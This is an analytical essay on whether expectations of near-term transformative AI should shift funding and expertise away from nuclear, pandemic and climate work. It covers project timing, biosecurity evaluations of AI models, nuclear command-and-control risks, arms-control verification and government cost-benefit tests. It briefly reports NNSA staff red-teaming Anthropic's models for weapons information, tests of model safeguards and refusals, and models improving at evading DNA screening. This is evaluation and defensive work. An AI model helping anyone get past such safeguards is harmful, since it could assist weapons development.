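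Clatterbuck did not want to replace one general rule with another, such as a 50 percent cut to the value of every non-AI project. A uniform cut would leave the projects' ranking unchanged. Suppose the hotline is worth 10 units before anyone considers AI, and controls on the ingredients for biological weapons are worth 6. A uniform cut leaves them at 5 and 3. But if AI makes the hotline obsolete sooner and gives attackers the knowledge they lack, the hotline might be worth 2 and the controls 9, so a funder who applied the uniform cut would choose the wrong project.

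The commenter who wanted people to ask whether they could do more good elsewhere also said they would be surprised if the most important problems were much the same whether timelines were short or long. Clatterbuck agreed that correcting one mistake could encourage the opposite one, and said the team had not comprehensively studied which problems would remain important if timelines were short. The objections therefore give the arms-control specialist a reason not to dismiss her work merely because it isn't about AI, but they don't show whether it is the best use of her time.

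### Judging projects instead of causes

In the comments, a reader suggested spending more on AI, keeping nuclear and pandemic funding steady because AI could increase both dangers, and cutting poverty, animal welfare and climate projects that take a long time to produce benefits. The reader had the impression that funders were instead maintaining support for global poverty and animal welfare, and that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically.

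Clatterbuck left the facts for the reader to judge but offered a possible explanation. If a donor treats AI and the other existential risks as one cause with a fixed budget, each extra dollar for AI comes from nuclear or pandemic work. Suppose a foundation spends $60 million on poverty and animals, $20 million on AI, and $20 million on nuclear war and pandemics. Moving $10 million to AI within the existential-risk budget would halve its nuclear and pandemic funding. The foundation's least useful project might instead be a slow one on poverty or animals, but nobody has compared such a project with the nuclear and pandemic work.

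Rethink Priorities has since begun to make comparisons of this kind. Its *Cross-Cause Fund*, which opened in May 2026, compares specific charitable funds directly instead of first dividing the money between causes. The fund uses a model that allows for uncertainty about AI, among other things, and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines in similar detail which obstacles hold poor countries back and whether AI will ease or worsen each one. A comparable study of nuclear risk would have to distinguish, for instance, a hotline that takes five years to open from a change to missile procedures that could take effect next year.

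## The case for redirecting nuclear and biosecurity experts and institutions toward AI

Some people who expect transformative AI soon would keep the experts and organisations that deal with nuclear war and pandemics but change what they work on. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) complained that effective altruists had divided into those who worked on AI because they expected it to transform the world and those who worked on other causes as if it would not. Häberli wanted people in every field to assume that AI would probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years and ask what they should do given that. The post was mainly about global health and animal welfare, but a forum user called Denkenberger replied with a proposal for work on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

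### Work that pays off sooner

Denkenberger thought AI probably makes nuclear conflict and engineered pandemics more likely, so nuclear and biosecurity work might stay about as important as before. But within each field, projects that take many years to produce results would lose priority to faster ones.

| Danger | Slow-payoff work, lower priority | Fast-payoff work, higher priority |
|---|---|---|
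| Nuclear war | Major cuts in arsenals, building up the field | Preventing a war that AI-enabled systems or AI-related tensions might cause, preparing to survive a nuclear war |
| Pandemics | Wide adoption of germicidal ultraviolet light and better air filtration | Preventing AI from enabling pandemics, early warning, rapid expansion of defences after an outbreak |
| Climate change | Cutting emissions | Adapting to disasters that could happen in the next couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once |

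Germicidal ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air, but it could take many years to install them in enough buildings to stop a pandemic. An early-warning system might be useful after a year or two, even if it covers only a few airports.

The proposal combines two separable changes, choosing faster projects and choosing projects that involve AI. Early-warning projects are fast, but they work equally well against a virus that AI had nothing to do with. A treaty on military AI involves AI but could take as long to negotiate as a cut in nuclear arsenals. For climate researchers, the change is mostly toward faster projects. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* addresses how rapid technological change should affect the value these researchers place on near-term work.

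A slow project can still be the better choice if it does enough good each year once it is running. Suppose an early-warning system takes one year to set up and then does 1 unit of good a year, while an ultraviolet lamp programme takes eight years to set up and then does 4 units a year. Suppose also that both stop being useful when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in five years, the warning system does 4 units of good and the lamps do none. If it arrives in 20 years, the warning system does 19 and the lamps do 48. A funder who thinks the two dates are equally likely should choose the lamps, which do 24 units on average, compared with 11.5 for the warning system. The warning system is the better choice only if the funder is more than about 88 percent sure of the early date. If the lamps did only 2 units a year, that threshold would fall to about 56 percent.

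Denkenberger's proposal therefore works best for people who are confident in short timelines, or whose slow projects were only slightly better than their fast ones to begin with. Toby Ord takes short timelines seriously, but he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that it would be a mistake for everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

### What biosecurity specialists do on AI

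Biosecurity specialists now have a regular role in the development of AI models. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes one of the larger programmes, run by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025, hiring people from virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares AI models with human experts. The team also tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The agents could use AI tools for designing proteins, but they applied their knowledge inconsistently across a whole design process.

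Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models' risks. The team has also supplied lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers of several leading models have used to remove material from their training data. This makes a model less able to help with a biological attack, whatever its user asks. Several companies pay to use the tests, and the team has a contract with the US government's centre for AI standards and a share in another with the EU's AI Office.

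This work can be useful quickly, because a company can use a test result when deciding whether to release a model next month. But the tests soon go out of date, so specialists have to keep writing new ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, a research institute that advises governments, found that many of the tasks in biology tests for AI no longer give evaluators useful information, although some harder tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Another RAND assessment, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), found that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which might let people with less training use it too.

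A more serious doubt is that the tests may not measure danger. Someone trying to release a virus has to obtain materials and get experiments to work in a lab, and a model that answers virology questions well might not help much with either. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how test scores translate into real-world risk, and made finding out a priority for 2026. Until this is known, demand from AI companies shows that the tests are useful to them, but not how many attacks the tests prevent.

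Safeguards also restrict only the models that have them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones. The strongest safeguards were in a handful of capable closed models, which users can reach only through the company that runs them. These safeguards provide little security if an equally capable model that anyone can download will answer the same questions.

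There is reason to keep some of the older biosecurity work, because it doesn't depend on safeguards in AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen, whichever model the customer used, if any. AI makes this screening harder, though. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* lists evading it among the tasks at which leading models are improving. Someone who has spent years on DNA screening could therefore move towards AI by testing the screening software against AI-designed sequences. Ultraviolet lamps also kill a virus wherever its design came from. If safeguards on models are likely to fail, the lamps become more valuable, which weakens the case for giving them low priority.

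AI work and the experts' earlier work can also support each other. SecureBio's AI team helped build a tool for an existing biosecurity early-warning project that searches genetic samples for signs of new outbreaks. The tool examines suspicious sequences, adds relevant facts and picks out the most important sequences for human experts to review.

### What nuclear specialists do on AI

One of the two main AI-related subjects for nuclear specialists to study is the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies Programme* studies what could go wrong. For example, officers might trust a computer's assessment too readily, or leaders might have less time to decide because everyone is using faster systems.

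The other subject is whether very capable AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Some writers on AI expect superintelligence to remove this ability. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, cite a prediction that superintelligent AI will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure whether this is possible, and think it is a mistake that discussions of military AGI usually leave out deterrence. The country that wins the race to AGI will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but if it might not survive, every nuclear power has a reason to take dangerous precautions, such as letting more officers order a launch or building systems that launch automatically.

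Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examine the same question in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). Their discussion of submarines shows what a nuclear specialist can add. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the sound is faint and distorted in a noisy ocean. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out signals that people would miss. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one might carry as many as 200 warheads, and could not rehearse the attack on the real target. A first strike that was 95 percent effective against a thousand warheads would leave 50, and few leaders would accept that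 risk.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think AI could make nuclear war more likely by encouraging arms races and giving leaders less time to respond. They also found that AI researchers at the leading companies and experts on nuclear deterrence rarely talk to each other, and that each group lacks knowledge the other has. An AI researcher may assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could find any submarine, while a deterrence expert may assume that AI will improve slowly enough for navies to adapt. They advise governments to start by increasing contact between the two groups and reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, especially through cyberattacks. They also recommend more effort on arms-control talks, which nuclear specialists already work on.

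Several programmes now try to bring the fields together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a training course for mid-career nuclear specialists, funded by a $400,000 grant. Participants keep their jobs while taking the course. They spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area learning how people build and test AI systems, then attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on policy problems such as early warning and crisis communications. The institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 members, chosen from more than 100 applicants, including people from the US military and the national laboratories. The grant works out to about $15,000 per member. The course runs from March to December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it has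 changed any policies.

The same institute runs a project on AI in nuclear command and control. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), the project has four working groups, and 83 people attended its general meeting in May 2026. Its executive committee brings together people who might otherwise have little reason to meet, including two retired US Air Force generals and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The project planned to give its recommendations to officials and AI companies by late 2026.

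Funders have started moving into AI too. Matthew Gentzel, a nuclear grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, belongs to one of the working groups and also mentors researchers. His page at MATS, a research training programme, lists the risk that a country will escalate a conflict because it believes a rival is about to build AGI. That could happen before anyone builds AGI, and even if the rival's project is failing, so research on this risk could be useful before the transition.

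Some nuclear experts work directly on the safety of AI models. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, spent a year trying to obtain dangerous information from Anthropic's models. The NNSA then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, written so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

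In tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier's overall accuracy of 96.2 percent implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300. With so few harmless prompts in the test, the classifier could still raise many false alarms among real users. When Anthropic began using it, it wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system corrected these mistakes by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

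The example shows that a government agency can share some of its knowledge without revealing its secrets. It also shows that such an arrangement can be fragile. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the order could affect this partnership, although the dispute had nothing to do with the classifier.

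AI researchers and safety specialists already meet more often in biology than in nuclear deterrence. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a two-day workshop in January 2026 where 22 people, including AI researchers, biosecurity experts and biotechnology leaders, worked in small teams on ways to reduce the risk. Biosecurity specialists can also offer help that AI companies want, since a company needs to know what its model can do before releasing it. Deterrence experts mostly advise governments, and their advice may take much longer to change anything.

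### Institutions as models for AI agreements

Countries have spent decades learning how to check one another's promises about nuclear weapons, and some of the people who did this could help design agreements on AI. Ord gave Wiblin an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to each other's territory, but neither trusted the other to do it. According to Ord, somebody eventually suggested sawing the bombers in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart with tractors, so that the other side's spy planes could see they would never fly again.

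No inspector had to enter a base or learn how the bombers worked. Ord's main point was that people took a long time to find this solution, whereas many who now say that nobody could verify an AI agreement have thought about it for less than a day. He suggested that countries could destroy AI chips in the same way, with each side giving up the same amount of computing capacity.

The details would be harder to work out than they were for bombers. Suppose one country has 10 million advanced chips and another has 2 million. If each destroys a million, the first country's advantage grows from 5:1 to 9:1, so the second would probably refuse. If each instead destroyed a tenth of its chips, the ratio would stay the same, but each would need to know how many chips the other had. Ord noted that many chips are not being tracked, and that nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into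 China.

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a country's records of its uranium and plutonium against what they find at its nuclear sites. This is possible because the material is physical, hard to make and needed in known amounts. Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies make the machines that produce those chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, want governments to take advantage of this to build an "Off Switch", technical and legal controls that would let them stop dangerous AI development. They think countries should build it before agreeing on whether to use it.

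A trained model is much harder to control than the chips that produced it, because it is a computer file that can be stolen without removing the original. A country that destroys a bomber has one fewer, but a country that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy in a different building. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem with plutonium, because nobody can duplicate it. An agreement that limits chips can slow the training of new models and restrict how many copies run at once, but it cannot get back a model that has already spread.

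The most advanced AI projects also belong to private companies. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them, so a treaty between governments covered nearly everyone who mattered. With AI, a government would first need the power to inspect its own companies, which would want to keep their methods secret from competitors and foreign inspectors. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is a small precedent for cooperating without sharing everything. The agency kept its classified information, the company kept its users' conversations private, and they tested the classifier on artificial examples.

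The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very slowly, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system may fall every year as researchers find more efficient methods. A chip limit that is safe when countries sign an agreement could be far too high two years later. Barnett and Scher warn that AI projects are probably easy to observe now because they need so many chips, but could become harder to observe. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its limits much faster than countries usually revise treaties.

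In public health, the International Health Regulations require a country that identifies a possible international health emergency to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports by asking the government to confirm them. It cannot force a government to be honest, but governments know in advance whom to tell and how quickly. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report when they find that a model has a dangerous new ability.

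The US government had no such routine in 2026, when Anthropic released Fable, a model related to one that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to SecureBio, officials worried that users would get around Fable's safeguards and raised this in informal talks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise again if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, when mistakes might be much worse. It wants access to models for independent evaluators, standard tests that make results comparable, and checks on who uses models' advanced biological abilities.

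Health reporting depends on signs that many people can see. Patients arrive at hospitals, doctors notice unusual symptoms, and travellers may carry an outbreak abroad even if a government hides it. But an AI model can have a new ability for months without anyone outside the company seeing any sign of it. A duty to report such abilities would need independent testers with access to unreleased models, because otherwise only the company would know that it had something to report.

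All this takes time, which is a problem for anyone who wants to redirect experts because AI is close. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons. If transformative AI arrives in five years, Denkenberger would give less priority to building an equivalent agency, because the benefits would come slowly. Smaller steps could come sooner, such as a reporting rule in one country or an agreement between two governments to count the chips in their largest data centres. The case for a full treaty organisation depends on AI arriving later, or on governments first slowing it down.

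### How much skill transfers

Researchers tend to do less influential work when they change subjects. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied papers and patents and found that the impact of new work fell steeply as researchers and inventors moved further from their earlier work. They call this the pivot penalty. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 25 million papers from 45 years, and that the penalty applied even to scientists who switched to Covid-19 when interest in the subject was extreme.

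Covid is a close parallel to AI, since it was an urgent problem that drew researchers from many other fields. But citations are an imperfect measure of how useful their work was. A paper that helped one hospital ventilate its wards might have saved lives without being cited much. The study also covers only research, whereas much of an arms-control specialist's work is negotiation. Governments may distrust each other over data centres for much the same reasons as they do over missile silos.

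The penalty grows with the distance moved, so the findings support redirecting specialists more than they support asking them to become AI researchers, as the 2022 advocate of AI work suggested to many biologists. A virologist who writes virology questions for an AI model has moved a much shorter distance than one who studies how a neural network represents its goals. Suppose the virologist's present work does 1 unit of good a year, and an ideal candidate would do 2 units by testing models or 3 by researching AI goals. If the virologist is 80 percent as effective as the ideal candidate at testing models but only 25 percent as effective at research on goals, the first job does 1.6 units and the second 0.75. Testing models is then the best choice even though research on goals is more important, and staying in the present job is better than moving to research on goals.

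Some specialists' skills transfer less well to AI. An inspector who can recognise a disguised centrifuge has no special ability to recognise a disguised data centre, although experience of how governments hide things might still help. A nuclear official can learn to ask better questions about AI systems from five days in the Bay Area and some monthly seminars, but is unlikely to learn enough to design a system that monitors chips. It might be quicker to teach arms control to a chip engineer for that work.

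Expertise in a field also does not enable someone to predict how AI will change it. Another commenter on Häberli's post argued that people working in global health, for example, cannot be expected to forecast how the world will change, and that they would plan better if skilled forecasters first described the broad changes to expect. Without that help, each field might redirect its work based on a different guess about the future.

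### What the old fields lose

How much redirection would harm a field depends on whether the field is short of people or money. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) gives some evidence about the nuclear field. The consortium, a group of foundations, received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy, one of its members, the promising proposals alone had asked for more than $68 million, so the consortium could pay for about 8 percent of what they requested.

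This suggests that many people want to do nuclear work but cannot find anyone to pay for it. If so, an expert who leaves a funded post to work on AI does limited damage, because somebody else can probably take the post. A donor who moves $1 million to AI does more damage, because nobody is waiting to replace the money. Some experts would still be hard to replace, such as a negotiator whom two rival governments trust.

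None of the 12 projects has AI in its title, although one is about emerging technologies and competition between the United States and China. Three are about nuclear weapons or escalation in space, and they received a quarter of the money. Funders have shown interest in AI elsewhere. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports a pledge to fund nuclear expertise, including its overlap with AI, and the Carnegie Corporation also paid for the training course. But these grants are not evidence that AI has taken over the nuclear field's budget.

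One of the grants provides $440,000 for crisis channels and routes to arms control between nuclear rivals. A channel that opened soon could pass Denkenberger's test without any mention of AI, because governments could use it in any crisis, including one over AI. Work on reducing arsenals would fail the test because it may take decades. Yet the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired, and Longview says no successor is under negotiation. If everyone who knows how to negotiate one spends the next ten years on AI and transformative AI does not arrive, there may still be no treaty and few people able to negotiate it.

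Redirecting experts toward AI takes less away from work on other risks when they keep their old jobs. Participants in the training course give up a week and some evenings, and can use what they learn in their existing nuclear work. SecureBio's AI team grew partly by hiring engineers, who would probably not otherwise have been preparing for pandemics. A biosecurity organisation that moved its staff from outbreak detection to testing AI models would give up much more of its existing work.

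Another risk is that experts will change only how they describe their work. When funders favour AI, a nuclear or biosecurity organisation has a reason to add AI to its proposals whether or not this makes the work more useful. The staff keep their jobs, and the funder believes it has responded to short timelines. This does some good if it keeps a valuable team together, but the funder may overlook a better project whose applicants were more candid.

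One can tell redirected work from relabelled work by asking what the organisation will now do that it would not have done before, and who will use the result. Lists of dangerous topics that AI developers use to filter their training data are plainly new work with a definite user. A conference on AI and strategic stability might be a useful introduction or last year's conference with a new title. If an arms-control specialist adds a page about AI to her grant proposal but still plans to open the same hotline in five years, short timelines reduce the hotline's value as much as they did before. She would change the project by finding two officers who can already call each other and, within a year, getting their governments to agree on what each will say when an AI system raises a false alarm.

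## Reasons to prevent catastrophes that do not depend on the long-term future

Someone who cares only about people alive today would also have reason to want a phone link that works within a year. Most of the case for shrinking work on other risks gives that person little reason to agree. The bottleneck argument concerns what shapes the long-term future. Ord's estimate of existential risk is a hundred times higher for AI than for nuclear war, but it leaves out wars that kill billions of people and still let the survivors rebuild. Only the argument from fewer years of exposure does not depend on the long-term future.

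Preventing extinction would be very important even if only existing people counted and none of them lived to see space settled. Each of them would lose about 40 years of life, a loss that Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction does not make everything else trivial. If possible people count as much as actual ones, the far future dominates these comparisons because it could hold so many people. Bostrom estimated that the stars in our galactic supercluster could support about 10^23 human beings, and that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years.

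### A government's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the test that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, often by looking at the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per expected life saved, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

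Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war covers only existential catastrophes. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, which leaves a risk of 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is steady. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

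They recommend measures including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that checks waste water for new pathogens, taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect ten years of this to cost less than $400 billion. The costs they list total about $320 billion, with $300 billion for biology and $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

Shulman and Thornley assume that this spending would lower the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, which would save an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80 percent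 of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if the risk falls by 0.5 points (which they consider more realistic), each life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the estimate rests on judgement rather than measurement. On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. At 0.01 points, the benefits would be about $160 billion even with the higher value of life and the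 lower discount rate, which is less than the package would cost.

A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of its parts would fail on their own. AI accounts for more than half the risk but gets about 3 percent of the money, so AI research could be making up for poor value elsewhere in the package. Shulman and Thornley make a separate case for the pandemic measures. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost, even if no worse pandemic ever happens. Shulman and Thornley make no such case for the nuclear measures, but on their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it removed about one three-hundredth of the decade's risk of full-scale nuclear war.

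### Deaths averted before AI arrives

Because the government's calculation covers only ten years, it does not depend on the world of 2045 resembling today's. A hypothetical example shows how much less a project achieves if AI arrives sooner. Suppose nuclear war has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 2 billion people. A foundation spends $1 billion on safer missile procedures, which take a year to introduce and then reduce the annual risk by a thousandth, from 0.5 to 0.4995 percent. Each year they avert 0.000005 × 2 billion, or 10,000, expected deaths. A hotline costs the same and works equally well, but takes five years to open. Both projects end 15 years from now or when transformative AI arrives and ends the nuclear danger, whichever comes first.

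| Transformative AI arrives after | Deaths averted by missile procedures | Cost per death averted | Deaths averted by hotline | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20,000 | $50,000 | 0 | n/a |
| 5 years | 40,000 | $25,000 | 0 | n/a |
| 10 years | 90,000 | $11,000 | 50,000 | $20,000 |
| 15 years or more | 140,000 | $7,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 |

If AI arrives in year ten, the missile procedures keep almost two-thirds of their benefit and the hotline keeps half. If it arrives in year three, the missile procedures still avert 20,000 expected deaths, but the cost per death averted is seven times as high.

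A count of deaths prevented leaves out how long the people saved go on to live, which AI could shorten. Someone saved in year five might have another 35 years to live, but would get only five of them if AI killed everyone in year ten. A 10 percent chance of that reduces the expected gain from 35 years to 32, and a 50 percent chance reduces it to 20.

AI could also make survival worth much more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence cures ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. Someone killed in a nuclear war the year before superintelligence arrived would lose all of that, instead of the usual 40 years, so the most important thing for people alive today would be to reach the transition alive and have it go well. On this view, a near and successful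 AI transition makes both AI safety and preventing nuclear war in the meantime more valuable. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse caring only about existing people as his overall view, though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

### Existing people, citizens and the poor

Person-affecting views value making people happy but give little or no value to creating happy people. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) roughly estimates the value of preventing extinction on such a view. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in total. Assuming a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth, the average estimate was $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. This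 is more cost-effective than health spending in rich countries, but less so than the best health programmes in poor ones.

The date of a catastrophe matters on some of these views. If only people alive today count, spending the same billion ten years from now does less good, because some of those people will have died and people born since do not count. This view already gives less weight to later decades, so the case for preventing catastrophes weakens less when AI cuts those decades off. Other person-affecting views also count anyone who will exist whatever we do, and on those views planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still terrible.

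Governments also have reason to act because protecting citizens from being killed is a large part of their job. Shulman and Thornley think this is a better basis for policy than longtermism. They argue that if the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would vote it out. Ord disagrees that the longtermist argument goes too far in this way. He says many moral views treat the permanent destruction of humanity as especially bad and worth much extra effort to avoid, some because of what we owe to the past. Shulman and Thornley do leave room for such concerns. For example, if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that could help survivors rebuild civilization, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

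Nuclear work gains the most from this change of measure. On Ord's figures, full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A longtermist gives most weight to the rarer kind, while a government protecting its citizens has nearly as much reason to prevent the wars from which humanity would recover. Even a longtermist may see less difference in importance between the two, because recovery depends on how many children the survivors have, as Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. If a war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its farms and factories, survivors would have about as much to live on per person as before. They might then have families of the usual size, and the population might stay at half what it would have been.

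The US test counts only American lives. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4 percent of them American. Fairness to the poorest is a reason to count the rest. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's own estimate is lower, but still in the billions. Most of the victims would be in countries that took no part in the war, and the poorest would be least able to buy the remaining food. But concern for the poorest is also a reason to spend the money on malaria nets instead. It may also be a reason to want AI sooner, since Bostrom argues that people who are poor, old or ill have less to lose from a risky transition and more to gain.

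Risk aversion also favours preventing deaths soon. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. To someone who would refuse, a year of ordinary life in the next few decades counts for more than a year in the centuries that AI might add. The danger of extinction can also make people impatient. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that everyone dies, a benefit due next year has a 95 percent chance of reaching anybody, but one due in ten years has only a 60 percent chance. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, conclude that because of this kind of impatience, people have less incentive to invest in avoiding extinction as the threat grows.

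### Applying the same measure to AI

An arms-control specialist who defends her work because it could save people alive today also has to count the people AI could kill. Measured by expected deaths over a century, the gap between AI and nuclear war is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in existential risk. A 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, while a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion comes to 250 million. That ratio is about three to one, and it would be smaller if some AI catastrophes left most people alive but powerless.

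Short timelines again widen the gap between AI and nuclear risk. Ord's 10 percent combined a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives within the century with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. For someone sure that it will arrive this decade, the risk is 20 percent, or 1.6 billion expected deaths. The nuclear risk for one decade is only about 0.5 percent, or 25 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, AI is about 60 times as large a threat to people now alive.

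Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts AI through much the same economic test as Shulman and Thornley. The best share of national income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Jones first uses deliberately low numbers, assuming that the risk is 1 percent, that spending 1 percent more lowers it by 0.01 percent, and that the rest of a person's life is worth 180 times their annual consumption. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 gives justified spending of 1.8 percent of national income. In a fuller model that places no value on future generations, spending at least 1 percent a year is justified in most cases, and the best amount averages above 8 percent across simulations. According to Gilson (2026), 1 percent is more than $310 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package includes about $1 billion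 a year for AI. Gilson also reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it.

Jones notes that the same framework could be applied to asteroids or climate change. But a foundation could not use either calculation to determine whether its next grant would save more lives in nuclear policy or in AI safety. A specialist in another risk can justify her work by its benefits to people alive now, but to argue that it is worth more than AI work, she would need to show that money goes much further in her field.

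### Existential risk or malaria nets

If only people now alive count, work on existential risks also competes with global health. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* roughly estimated the cost of saving one life, or the equivalent, at $375 for work on AI, $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for health programmes such as distributing malaria nets. The post treated these as roughly equal because most of the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It concluded that anyone who puts existential risk far ahead of everything else probably needs to care about future people.

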